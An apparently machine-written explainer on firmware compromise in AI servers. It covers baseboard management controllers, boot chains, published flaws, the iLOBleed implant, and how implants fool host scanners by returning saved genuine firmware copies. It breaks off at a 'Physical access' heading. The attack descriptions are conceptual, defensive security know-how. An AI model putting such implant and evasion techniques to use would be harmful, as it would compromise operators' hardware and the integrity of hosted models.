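# Independent hardware monitoring against firmware compromise in AI servers

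## What is firmware in an AI server, and what would it mean to watch it from outside?

Independent hardware monitoring uses a separate device to check whether a computer is running the code it should. The device takes its own measurements, such as the power a chip draws, and sends its findings over its own connection, so the result doesn't depend on anything installed on the computer. This matters most for firmware, which is software stored on a hardware component to start and control it. An attacker who alters firmware works beneath the operating system, while the programs that normally look for intruders run on top of it.

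According to *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), almost all electronic devices contain some firmware, which is stored in memory that keeps its contents without power. In a server, that memory is usually a flash chip on the circuit board. Most flash chips are rewritable so that manufacturers can fix faults in the firmware after sale, but an attacker with the right access can also rewrite them. Malicious code placed in firmware by an attacker is called an implant.

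### One server, part by part

NVIDIA's DGX B300, a server for training and running AI models, is a good example because its documentation is unusually specific. NVIDIA lists its power consumption as 14.5 kW, most of which presumably goes to its eight accelerators, the chips (here GPUs) that do the computation for AI models. The August 2026 release notes, *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1*, list 21 kinds of component with their own firmware versions.

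Even that is an undercount, because one entry covers all eight GPUs and the entry for the power supplies has three version numbers. Several components inside a single accelerator also typically have their own firmware, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). Regenscheid's 2017 draft of NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* put the number of small processors with programmable firmware in a computer at "tens or hundreds". The parts also come from many companies. The list for the previous generation of the server, NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, covers parts from Intel, Broadcom, Astera Labs, Samsung, Micron, Kioxia, Delta and LiteOn.

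| Part | Number in a DGX B300 | What its firmware can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Main processors, started by the UEFI firmware | 2 | Main memory and the devices attached to it |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | 1 | Power, screen and keyboard, boot settings, firmware updates; in some designs also main memory and the UEFI flash chip |
| Accelerators | 8 | Their own memory, which holds model and data during computation, and the links to other accelerators |
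| Cluster network cards | 8 | Traffic between servers, which passes directly to and from the accelerators |
| Data processing units (DPUs) | 2 | Storage and management traffic |
| Storage drives | 10 | Everything saved on them, including the operating system |
| Power supplies | 12 | The electricity for all other parts |
| Switches and programmable logic chips | several | The connections between parts, and basic functions without which the server does not start |

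UEFI firmware, which people often still call the BIOS, starts the main processor and loads the operating system. A DPU is a network card with its own processors and memory. It can run security software separately from the host, which is the main processor and its operating system.

The BMC, a small separate computer on the motherboard for managing the server remotely, has the widest access to the server. CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, stresses that it works even when the system is shut down. The security researcher HD Moore describes it as a separate machine with its own processor, memory, flash chip, copy of Linux and user accounts. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) shows that one login gives control of the keyboard and screen, the power switch, the boot disk and firmware updates. On one Hewlett Packard Enterprise model, the controller can also read and write the host's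 main memory through a 16-megabyte window, without involving any program on the host. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security team used a common type of BMC to rewrite settings in the host's flash chip.

The right-hand column of the table understates things, because parts can reach one another. Moore's diagrams put the network card, the power supply and the GPU on one management bus with the BMC. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's GPUs, assumes in its threat model an attacker who can access a GPU's configuration through the BMC and can overwrite the firmware stored on the card. Peripheral cards can affect the host too. Regenscheid points out that network cards and GPUs may carry an "expansion ROM", firmware that the main processor executes during start-up. An implant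 in a card's expansion ROM therefore ends up running on the host.

### From power-on to a running job

A server starts running firmware as soon as it is plugged in, before anyone presses the power button. The power supplies, which have small processors of their own, feed a standby circuit that powers everything that has to work while the server is "off".

Roots of trust are among the first parts to start. A root of trust is a small hardware component that is assumed to behave correctly and from which other checks start. The B300 has separate root-of-trust chips for the BMC, the UEFI firmware and the tray that holds the GPUs. According to one answer in a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, the external chip for the GPU starts before the GPU's own security processor, checks that processor's firmware,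 and controls the flash chip. The external chips for the BMC and the UEFI firmware presumably also start first.

Then the BMC boots, and the server's power light flashes once a second. The machine is still off in the ordinary sense, but an administrator or an attacker can already reach the BMC over the network. If fewer than three of the twelve power supplies work, start-up stops here and only the BMC is available.

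When someone presses the power button, or sends the same command through the BMC, the light flashes four times a second and the main processors begin to run the UEFI firmware. This firmware prepares main memory, finds the attached devices and runs a self-test. The host also runs expansion ROMs at this stage. Moore reports that on some Dell servers the host also runs programs from the BMC, which presents them to the UEFI firmware on virtual disks. These programs run before any operating system starts.

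Meanwhile, each GPU has been starting up without waiting for the main processor. Its security processor runs from unchangeable memory as soon as the GPU has power. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the next steps on NVIDIA's two recent GPU generations, Hopper and Blackwell. Once the UEFI firmware has handed over to the Linux operating system and Linux has loaded the GPU driver, the driver waits until the security processor is ready. It then sends that processor the main-memory location of another piece of GPU firmware, along with the firmware's cryptographic fingerprint and a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts the new firmware, which checks and starts the program that manages the GPU from then on. The GPU therefore gets some of its firmware from the host at start-up, not from a flash chip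 on the card.

The operating system can start the AI job only after all this. By then the UEFI firmware has done most of its work, though Regenscheid notes that part of it stays in main memory and can still execute. The firmware of the BMC, the GPUs, the network cards, the drives and the power supplies keeps running throughout the job.

Some firmware also keeps running when the server is switched off. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide* lists the steps needed before newly installed firmware takes effect. An administrator must reset the BMC separately, fully power cycle the system for the UEFI firmware and the GPU tray, and cut the current to every power supply for the external roots of trust and the programmable logic. An ordinary reboot of the operating system therefore leaves much of the firmware running as before, along with any implant in it.

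### Inside, built in, or separate

How far outside a check really sits depends on which firmware must be intact for an alarm to get through.

A security program on the server, such as a virus scanner, depends on firmware for nearly all of what it reads, because it reads through the operating system, which in turn depends on the firmware that loaded it. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* notes that the usual security software runs above the management controller and may have little view of what happens at that lower level.

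A security function built into the monitored chip is more secure. The GPU's security processor works independently of the host, so an attacker who controls only the operating system does not control it. Functions like this also make attestation possible, in which a device issues a signed report of the firmware it has loaded. In NVIDIA's scheme, each attesting component signs with a private key that no other component has, and a chain of certificates leads back to the company, so a remote recipient can check where the report came from. The weakness is that the checker shares its silicon and manufacturer with the thing it checks, so both can be compromised together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also observes that when the same chip both runs the work and verifies it, better security features may mean delaying or changing the whole chip, which chip makers have strong commercial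 reasons to avoid.

An independent hardware monitor is a device that measures another device and reports on it without relying on the measured device's software or firmware. For example, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a current probe clamped around the power cable of a single NVIDIA GPU. The probe picks up the magnetic field that the current produces, and a separate instrument digitises the signal. Current draw and electromagnetic emission are both side channels, which are physical by-products of computation that carry information about it.

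*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a second experiment with the same kind of probe, assumes that the GPU's operator can run any software on it but cannot touch the probe. The verifier owns the probe and holds a reference, a set of recordings of known good behaviour to compare with new measurements. An attacker can still change how much current the GPU draws by changing what it computes, but cannot alter the probe's record of that current. Both experiments tried to recognise which AI job a GPU was running, and neither looked for altered firmware, so they are better evidence for monitoring a GPU with a separate probe than for detecting firmware compromise that way.

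Some devices fall between these descriptions. An external root of trust is a separate chip, but it checks stored firmware and does not measure what the running device does. A DPU has its own processors and can inspect traffic without the host's help, but it sits inside the server and adds firmware that somebody has to trust. NVIDIA's *CEC and BMC Firmware Operations* shows that the BlueField DPU has its own BMC and another control chip, both with updatable firmware.

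Defense in depth means placing several protections in an attacker's way, so none of these checks has to stop every attack alone. It helps to the extent that the protections fail for different reasons. If two checks each miss one attack in ten and their failures are unrelated, about one in a hundred gets past both, but if the same flaw causes both to miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea by requiring two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, on links between sites.

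### What control of firmware is worth to an attacker

That draft standard is also a useful guide to motives, because it addresses the most capable attackers an AI developer could face. These are state operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years, with budgets of up to a billion dollars. The targets Thiergart and colleagues name are the models, the research and software behind them, the data that goes into them, and their outputs.

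The obvious target for an attacker is the model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. During a job the weights sit in accelerator memory, and they get there through some combination of drives, main memory and network cards, so an implant in any of several parts might be able to reach them. Regenscheid lists data theft among the things a compromised network card could do. But the weights of a large model are a lot of data, and a thief has to move them out of the building. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth that holds even if every other protection fails.

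An attacker could tamper with a model without any such flow of data, by altering training data so that the finished model has a hidden flaw, or by changing the model's outputs while it is in use. Regenscheid warns that compromised drive firmware could corrupt user or platform data. If a drive altered a few records as it read them, the accelerators would probably do much the same arithmetic at much the same power, so this would be harder for an outside sensor to detect than the theft of a whole model.

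Some attackers may only want lasting access to a server. Reinstalling the operating system writes only to the host's disk, and as Moore points out, even replacing the disk leaves the BMC's flash chip untouched. An implant on that chip can sit idle for months until the attacker has a use for it, and while it is idle, a monitor that tracks behaviour has very little to measure.

Finally, an attack on firmware can leave a machine inoperable. Regenscheid notes that the damage may be permanent or last until the original manufacturer reprograms the machine, and that corrupted programmable logic can have the same effect. An alarm raised after the damaging write is too late to save that server, but it may still help protect others in the building.

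## How does server firmware get compromised, and why can software not see it?

An attacker can compromise a server's firmware over the network, from the server's own operating system, through a malicious update, or by tampering with the hardware before it reaches its owner. Researchers have demonstrated the first three, and real attackers have broken into BMCs. A security company has described in detail an implant it found in working servers. Software has difficulty detecting such an implant because most of what it can learn about the firmware comes from the firmware itself.

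### In over the network

The BMC is the obvious target because it answers on the network even when the server is off. In August 2026, HD Moore, co-founder of the security company runZero, presented the largest recent survey of its weaknesses, with 123 confirmed flaws in server-management devices from 31 vendors. Nine were critical and 14 were high severity. runZero lists controllers from HPE, Dell, Supermicro and Fujitsu among the affected products, along with AMI's MegaRAC and the open-source OpenBMC, two packages that other companies build into their own controllers. Moore says NVIDIA and the largest cloud companies use OpenBMC. On 15 September, runZero disclosed critical OpenBMC flaws that let an attacker bypass the login or gain higher privileges.

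Most of the 123 flaws require a valid login, but four chains of flaws, in three vendors' software, give an attacker with no password full administrator rights. Moore found it harder to get from there to the stored firmware, and harder still to reach the host. The percentages below therefore measure how many devices an attacker could take over, but they are weak evidence of how many could easily receive an implant.

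| Moore's 2026 scans | Public internet | Sample of internal networks |
|---|---|---|
| Management devices counted | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| BMCs among them | 82,455 | 130,430 |
| Open to an attacker with no password, older flaws only | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Open to an attacker with no password, new flaws included | 22.9% | 29.2% |
| Give out a password hash before login | 18.6% | 47.4% |

A password hash is a scrambled form of a password, and an attacker who has one can try to recover the password without contacting the server again. The leak comes from the specification of IPMI, the most common protocol for managing servers through a BMC, so an ordinary patch does not remove it. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) reports a separate count by researchers at Lava, which is close to Moore's 23,288.

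The gap between the two columns is smaller than it looks. More than a fifth of the internet addresses were decoys that defenders set up to attract attackers, and Moore left them in the total. Without them, about 29% of the devices on the internet would be open to an attacker with no password, much the same as inside company networks. The internal sample is also biased, because it comes from runZero's customers, but it is probably still more relevant to an AI developer, which would normally keep its BMCs off the internet. Owners can't always control this, though. Kerner (2026), in *Out of band, out of mind*, explains that many servers have one network port for both the host and the BMC, and that after a configuration reset the BMC can pick up an address on whatever network the port is plugged into.

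NVIDIA's study of BMC firmware, which Moore dates to 2023, covered a single package that AMI supplies to much of the industry. Without the source code, NVIDIA's security team found 18 flaws and built nine working exploits. One of them ran the team's own code on the BMC before any login. From the BMC, the team opened a command line on the host without a password and could also turn off Secure Boot, the check meant to stop a server from starting unsigned software. The firmware lacked several protections that are standard on modern systems, which made the exploits easier to write. AMI has since patched the flaws.

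### An 18-year-old flaw in start-up code

An attacker on the network does not always need the BMC. Most hardware makers build their UEFI firmware from EDK II, open-source code maintained by the TianoCore project. In October 2026, TianoCore disclosed a flaw in the part of EDK II that loads a server's operating system over the network. Companies often start servers this way when they set up many at once.

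According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), an attacker who can reach a machine during that short window can run code on it before the operating system loads, without a password. The only guaranteed result is a crash, because running code also requires knowing which build of the firmware the target has. TianoCore rated the flaw, CVE-2026-97631, at 9.5 out of 10. (CVE numbers are the standard labels for publicly known flaws.)

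The faulty code dates from April 2008. Google's firmware team found it in May 2026 with a review system built on the company's Gemini models, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it again in early September from the source code alone. Nobody had been responsible for maintaining that part of EDK II since mid-2023. Google and Anthropic had planned to keep the flaw secret until January, but Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that AMI publicly posted a description and a fix in September, which forced TianoCore to publish early.

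The repaired source code is available, but each manufacturer has to build it into new firmware for each model. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach deployed machines. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) noted on 2 December that nobody had reported an attack using the flaw, although exploit code was already public.

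AI also did much of the searching in Moore's project. In one month it used 38 billion tokens, the units of text that language models read and write, on firmware from 40 vendors. A good deal of this work was wasted, with 396 failed experiments on record, but attackers can presumably run the same kind of search without having to write advisories or wait for vendors.

### In from the host, an update or a supplier

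An intruder who has broken into the operating system by ordinary means can often compromise the BMC too. The host and the BMC are connected inside the server, and Moore shows that on many models neither authenticates the other. A program with full control of the host can therefore create an administrator account on the BMC, or install new firmware there, without knowing any BMC password. Two generations of an ASPEED BMC chip also let the host read and write all of the controller's memory. Researchers disclosed this in January 2019, but affected parts shipped for years afterwards.

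This matters a lot for rented servers, where the customer fully controls the operating system. *A Historic First*, by the firmware security company Eclypsium, recounts its 2019 CloudBorne demonstration, which showed that a tenant could leave an implant in a cloud server's BMC that would still be there for the next tenant. According to Moore, some cloud providers now switch off the internal channel for this reason.

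Manufacturers normally sign their firmware updates so that a server can reject any others, but the signature checks can have flaws. Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* describes two that the security company Binarly found in Supermicro BMCs in 2025. Either could leave malicious firmware in place permanently. The researcher who described the flaws to Ars Technica said that the affected machines included some in AI data centres. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* raises the possibility that an attacker could also break into the manufacturer and tamper with an update there. An update altered before the manufacturer signed it would presumably carry a valid signature.

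The evidence here for tampering before delivery is thinner. Moore points to counterfeit parts and second-hand circuit boards, which could attack the BMC over the management bus because the BMC accepts any part connected to it. Eclypsium warns that weaknesses can enter a server early in its supply chain. Neither gives a case of a server that arrived with an implant. CloudBorne is probably the closest to a demonstration, since the next tenant received a server that somebody else had already altered.

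### Confirmed attacks

Everything so far shows what researchers could do, but there is also official evidence of real attacks. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws that the agency has evidence somebody has used against real targets. On 25 June 2025, CISA added a BMC flaw to the catalogue for the first time. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085 in AMI's MegaRAC, has the maximum severity score of 10 out of 10.

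The flaw lets a remote attacker skip the login and become administrator. According to Eclypsium, which disclosed it in March 2025, the attacker can then control the server, alter its BMC or UEFI firmware, permanently damage the hardware by setting wrong voltages, or trigger endless reboots that the owner cannot stop. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* reported at the time that Eclypsium had confirmed the flaw on servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo, and had found more than 1,000 possibly vulnerable controllers on the internet. AMI had a patch ready, but server makers still had to pass it on to their customers.

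CISA's listing establishes that somebody used the flaw, but it does not name a victim or an attacker, or show that anyone left an implant. Attackers often do not need an implant, because a BMC login already gives them control of the server's power and boot disk.

Attackers had broken in through BMCs before this, although this was the first such attack to reach the catalogue. According to Moore, attackers used an HPE flaw for break-ins in 2017 and 2018, and a ransomware group called JungleSec also got in through BMCs in 2018. When Eclypsium later searched the internet for HPE controllers, it found 7,799, of which 44 had obvious signs of ransomware on the login screen. Those signs are fairly hard to misread, although Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells products that check firmware.

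### iLOBleed, an implant in HPE servers

Confirmed implants are much rarer. The best-documented case is iLOBleed, which the Tehran security firm Amnpardaz described in a report on 28 December 2021. iLO, short for "integrated lights-out", is HPE's name for its BMC.

According to The Record's summary of the report, *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*, Amnpardaz had since 2020 investigated several incidents in which an unidentified attacker had hidden inside the iLO of servers at Iranian organisations. By the time its analysts found the malicious code, the attacker had decided to wipe the servers' disks. The implant did this repeatedly, at intervals. Amnpardaz suspected that the repetition was meant to catch administrators who reinstalled the operating system and thought the trouble was over.

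The implant disguised its code as one of the iLO firmware's own modules. It also blocked firmware updates, which might have removed it. The upgrade still looked normal to an administrator, and afterwards the iLO displayed the new version number on its web page and elsewhere.

The one visible fault in the disguise was the iLO login page. HPE had redesigned it between versions, and the implant did not copy the new design. Amnpardaz published a picture of an infected controller that displays version 2.55 on the login page of version 2.30. Anyone who knew the real page could tell the difference, but most administrators would not think to check.

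Nobody has explained publicly how the attacker got in. According to The Record, the attacker may have either exploited a flaw in old iLO firmware or moved in from an already infected host. HPE (2022) linked the implant to a flaw in iLO 4 that it had patched in 2017, and said that the newer iLO 5 was not affected. Eclypsium partly disagrees, arguing that iLO 5 servers are also at risk if an attacker can install an older version of the firmware.

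Much of this rests on one company's investigation, and SecurityWeek noted that no further information about the victims was available. However, HPE's advisory repeats the finding without disputing it, and the technical details are specific enough that other specialists could have challenged them. The hardware is also still in use. Moore's 2026 work found 669 iLO 4 controllers that still had their factory password.

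No AI developer appears among the victims in these accounts. Eclypsium argues that AI data centres are attractive targets, but it does not name one that an attacker has hit. Kerner reports that some of the devices in Moore's survey held a million dollars' worth of GPUs behind a web login with no password, which shows that they were exposed but not that anyone broke in. The absence of a public case is only weak reassurance, because an implant that quietly copied model weights would give its victim much less reason to look than iLOBleed did. iLOBleed was discovered on servers that it was being used to destroy, and Amnpardaz thought it a blunder to use such a costly tool for something so noticeable.

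### Why a scanner reports a clean server

Suppose a security team wants to check a BMC's firmware. The manufacturer has published the cryptographic fingerprint of the genuine firmware, a short value that changes if any part of the firmware changes. The team runs a scanner on the host to compare this fingerprint with that of the firmware installed on the BMC.

1. The scanner requests a copy of the BMC's firmware from the operating system.
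2. The operating system passes the request to the BMC, because the flash chip belongs to the BMC and the host usually has no other way to read it.
3. The BMC's firmware is supposed to read the chip and return the contents. An implant in that firmware can return a saved copy of the genuine version.
4. The scanner calculates the fingerprint of the copy, finds that it matches the published one, and reports that the firmware is clean.

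The scanner has worked correctly, but on false data. Checking the digital signature would not help, because the saved copy and its signature are both genuine. Running the scanner on a different machine would not help either, as long as the BMC still supplies the copy.

iLOBleed used a simpler version of this trick, with a false version number in place of a false copy. Amnpardaz did publish fingerprints of the infected firmware, as Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security* mentions. But an owner who wanted to use them first needed a trustworthy copy of the firmware on the chip, which brings back the original problem.

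Eclypsium makes the same argument about anything beneath the operating system, including UEFI firmware and hard drive firmware. A drive's firmware handles every request to read the drive, so it can return clean contents to a scanner and altered contents to the server at start-up. UEFI firmware can alter the operating system while loading it, before any scanner starts.

Software checks are still useful, because a false answer has to agree with everything else an owner might look at, and the login page shows how easily an attacker can miss something. Eclypsium responded to iLOBleed by adding checks for inconsistent behaviour in BMCs. Such checks force an attacker to do more work and may well catch a careless one. They can't rule out an implant whose author anticipated them, and after a public report the next author knows which mistake to avoid.

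The usual repairs have the same problem as the scanner. iLOBleed survived a reinstallation of the operating system and could wipe the new one as well. A firmware update is also unreliable, because the BMC normally installs its own updates, so the code being replaced controls the replacement. An owner who suspects an implant needs a way to rewrite the flash chip without going through the BMC.

Even an accurate copy of the flash chip's contents does not always reveal a compromise. When Google's team tested the EDK II flaw, the team's code altered the UEFI firmware's signature checks, and the machine then started an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still on. A program checking the Secure Boot setting would presumably have found nothing wrong. The alteration appears to have been only in main memory, since code delivered through this flaw runs once and does not survive a restart unless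 the attacker uses it to install something else. If so, the firmware on the flash chip would have matched the manufacturer's version exactly while the machine ran an altered version.

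## What do roots of trust and attestation catch, and what do they miss?

A scanner on the host fails against a BMC implant because the implant supplies the firmware copy that the scanner inspects. A root of trust avoids this problem by examining firmware before it runs, when any malicious code in it is still just data on a chip. This defends well against an attacker who rewrites stored firmware, but much less well against one who leaves the stored copy alone or uses a flawed version that the manufacturer signed.

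### Protection, detection and recovery

The usual reference, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (NIST, 2018, SP 800-193), sets out three things a server's hardware and firmware should do.

Protection means preventing unauthorised changes. The normal method is to authenticate every update cryptographically, according to *Firmware Resiliency*, a guide from the open-source root-of-trust project OpenPRoT. Detection means discovering a change that got through. Recovery means restoring a good version, which requires a clean copy that the attacker could not reach. Recovery would have mattered a lot with iLOBleed because it blocked firmware updates.

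The guidelines cover more than the UEFI firmware. AMI's *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience* lists management controllers, storage devices, network controllers and GPUs among the parts that need protection. AMI describes detection as finding unauthorised changes to firmware and critical data before the device executes them. A server can therefore meet the detection requirements and still miss a change that an attacker makes to firmware already running.

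The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared designs for data centre hardware, starts from the same three duties. In its model, every device needs its own root of trust, which verifies the firmware at start-up, keeps it authentic during updates and recovers it after corruption. A main root of trust does this for the whole server.

### Signature checks and measured boot

A root of trust begins with a small program fixed in the silicon at manufacture and the manufacturer's public key, or a fingerprint of that key. At power-on, the program reads the first piece of firmware from the flash chip, calculates its fingerprint, and uses the public key to check its signature. A valid signature means that someone holding the private key signed the firmware and that it has not changed since. The firmware then starts and checks the next piece in the same way. If a check fails, the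 server stops or loads a recovery copy.

A signature check on its own leaves no record. Every version that the manufacturer ever signed may pass, and somebody in another building can't find out which one started. Measured boot adds the record. Before a new piece of firmware starts, the code already running takes its fingerprint, called a measurement, and combines it with a number in a protected register:

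new value = H(old value || measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into a 256-bit number, and || joins the two inputs end to end. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen output. The register typically sits in a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) and starts at zero when the server restarts. Software can add measurements to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value.

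Suppose a server measures its UEFI firmware (A), then the expansion ROM on a network card (B), then the program that loads the operating system (C). The register goes through three values:

1. V1 = H(0 || A)
2. V2 = H(V1 || B)
3. V3 = H(V2 || C)

Suppose an attacker has altered the expansion ROM, so its measurement is B* instead of B. V1 is still correct, but the second value becomes H(V1 || B*), which differs from V2. The third value is therefore wrong too, even though the operating system loader is genuine. By then the malicious ROM may be running, and it can add any number of further measurements. To hide the change, it would have to find one that returns the register to V3, which is computationally infeasible.

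Attestation depends heavily on the code that takes the first measurement. An attacker who controls that code can make it record the expected measurement while starting different firmware, and every later step will look right. The first measuring code therefore has to be unchangeable, or a root of trust has to check it before it runs.

### Attestation with a fresh challenge

A correct register value helps a remote owner only if the owner can be sure it came from the register. Remote attestation provides that assurance in four steps.

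1. The checker generates a large random number, which nobody has used before, and sends it to the server as a challenge.
2. The root of trust signs the random number together with the register's current value, using a private key that never leaves the hardware.
3. The server returns the signed report and a log of the individual measurements.
4. The checker verifies the signature and its certificates, confirms that the report contains the right random number, recalculates the chain from the log, and compares each measurement with a reference.

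The random number prevents replays, in which an implant saves a report from before the infection and sends it every time. A saved firmware copy can fool a scanner in the same way. The log doesn't need separate protection, because a falsified log would not produce the signed value.

An implant might still forward the challenge to a clean machine and return that machine's report, so the checker needs to know which key belongs to which server. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype of such a link built at NIST. The manufacturer stores a signed description of the device's components in the device and ties it to the hardware root of trust. The buyer checks the description against the actual components on delivery and can repeat the check while the device is in use. The project included Dell and HPE servers and three Seagate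 drives that support firmware attestation.

That partly addresses the risk that somebody alters a server before delivery. It was a prototype, though, and Diamond and colleagues warned adopters to expect gaps. Keeping the references up to date is probably the harder job in an AI data centre, because each server has so many pieces of firmware. Each legitimate update changes a measurement, and a checker with an old reference will raise a false alarm.

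### A guard in front of the flash chip

Intel Platform Firmware Resilience (PFR) is a well-documented example of using a separate chip to guard firmware. It puts a programmable logic chip on the connection between the flash chips and the two computers that boot from them, the BMC and the host.

When the server receives power, the guard starts first and holds the BMC and the host in reset, so neither can execute anything. It reads the flash chips directly and checks the firmware's signatures. If the working copy of the firmware fails the check, the guard overwrites it with a recovery copy from a protected part of the flash. It lets the BMC and the host start only after that. It also runs timers during start-up and can restore the recovery copy if the firmware hangs.

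The guard stays on the connection afterwards. It lets the BMC and the host read their firmware but blocks commands to erase or write the protected areas, whichever program sends them. To install an update, the BMC or the host puts a signed package in a separate holding area. The guard then resets the machine, checks the package and copies the update itself.

This removes the dependence that iLOBleed exploited. Such an implant would be hard to write into protected flash. If it got there some other way, it would fail the next start-up check, and the guard could replace it without relying on the infected BMC.

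Some of the flash has to remain writable because the firmware stores its settings there. A filter cannot easily distinguish a harmful setting from a useful one. The guard also protects only the flash chips behind it. Drives, network cards and GPUs generally keep their firmware elsewhere, and the guard doesn't inspect main memory.

### A root of trust inside the chip

Caliptra is an open-source design for a root of trust that chip makers build into their own processors and accelerators. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it together in 2022. Caliptra measures the chip's firmware as the chip starts and signs the attestation reports. It derives its signing keys from both a secret unique to the chip and the firmware measurements, so altered firmware gets a different key and can't sign as the firmware it replaced.

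| | Intel PFR | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Separate chip on the circuit board | Inside the processor or accelerator |
| Main task | Checks, guards and restores firmware in flash | Measures the chip's own firmware and signs reports about it |
| Filters later writes to flash | Yes | No |
| What an attacker with access to the board can reach | The wiring between guard and processor | Nothing comparable without attacking the chip itself |
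| What adding it requires | A new circuit board design | A new chip design |

The two do different jobs, and a server can use both. The Open Compute Project published its S.O.L.I.D. security requirements in January 2026. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, S.O.L.I.D. requires a dedicated root of trust for secure start-up, measured boot and firmware updates, and names Caliptra as the preferred implementation. The article promotes an auditing service from the test company Keysight, which is a reason to discount its praise somewhat.

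S.O.L.I.D. requires a root of trust to measure the firmware of every type of device, but its separate category of requirements for the root of trust itself applies to servers, accelerators and network appliances such as switches. Semiconductor Engineering does not list that category for network cards or drives, which is a bit concerning given what a compromised drive could do to training data. A device can also miss a requirement and still get a good assessment if the reviewer documents that it is secure regardless.

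NVIDIA's current AI servers, such as the DGX B300, combine external root-of-trust chips with a security processor in each GPU. An attacker who rewrites the BMC's flash chip in one of these servers should therefore face a check that the BMC does not control. In January 2026, NVIDIA announced that its next generation, Vera Rubin, would extend the company's protected computing mode across a whole rack, including the links between GPUs.

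### What gets past the checks

All these mechanisms mainly establish what a device loaded when it started, and a BMC may then run for months. If an attacker breaks into the running BMC and changes only its memory, the flash chip still holds genuine firmware and the register still holds the correct value. Asking for attestation every minute does not solve this, because each report has a fresh random number and signature but contains a measurement from start-up. Frequent reports do reveal a restart into different firmware, and an attacker who changes only memory has to break in again after each restart.

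Genuine firmware can also be flawed. Manufacturers presumably signed firmware containing the EDK II flaw for years. A signature check would have accepted all of it, and attestation would have correctly reported it as the manufacturer's own version. Stolen signing keys also defeat signature checks, because an attacker can use them to sign malicious firmware. In 2023, a ransomware group published firmware keys it had taken from the computer maker MSI. Attestation can still catch malicious firmware signed with stolen keys if the checker accepts only particular measurements, because the firmware would not match any of them.

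A manufacturer's signature on an old firmware version remains valid after the manufacturer fixes a flaw in it, so an attacker who can install firmware may reinstall the flawed version, as Eclypsium warned about iLO 5. The standard remedy is a hardware counter that can only increase, with the device rejecting any firmware whose number is lower than the counter. S.O.L.I.D. makes rollback protection mandatory. Operators have reason to dislike it, because they sometimes need to return to an old version when a new one causes trouble.

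#### When the check itself is wrong

Some attacks defeat the verification directly. CVE-2025-6198, one of the two Supermicro flaws that Binarly found in 2025, is in the logic that validates BMC firmware images. Supermicro (2025) acknowledged that an attacker can update the firmware with a specially crafted image. The official record covers the X13SEM-F motherboard and rates the flaw 7.2 out of 10. The attack works over the network but requires a highly privileged account, which lowers the score. A US government assessment added to the record in September 2025 listed no known exploitation and described the technical impact as total.

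Binarly reported that its altered image also got past the board's root of trust. If so, the owner would in one respect have been worse off than with no check, because a successful verification is a reason to stop looking. Comparing an independent copy of the flash chip's contents byte by byte with the published firmware would still have revealed the change.

#### Firmware that nobody checks

A small processor that the designers of a protected environment trusted without verifying can also undermine that environment. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) describes an example in Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones and other small devices. These GPUs can run sensitive work in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the operating system is not supposed to be able to read. But the operating system also supplies the firmware for the microcontroller that manages the GPU, and the microcontroller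 accepts it without checking a signature.

An earlier attack, MOLE, used malicious microcontroller firmware to copy protected data at more than 40 megabytes per second. It could also change an AI model's results while everything appeared normal. The memory protections were working, but the microcontroller had legitimate access to the data they protected.

Hasan proposes that the most privileged layer of software should check the firmware's signature and version, then lock the memory that holds it before the GPU starts. Without the lock, an attacker could swap the firmware between the check and its use. In tests, the scheme rejected altered firmware and blocked later overwriting, and verification took 1.34 milliseconds on average. However, the tests ran in an emulation on Google Colab, an online programming service, so they are much stronger evidence for the design's logic than for its speed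 or security on a real chip. The version rule also needs work because it accepts only firmware newer than the last accepted version. Read literally, this would reject the current version at the next start-up.

The attack does not apply directly to NVIDIA's recent data centre GPUs, whose security processor checks the signature on the firmware it receives from the host. It's still a useful warning about AI servers, which contain many small processors that their owners have never examined.

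#### Physical access

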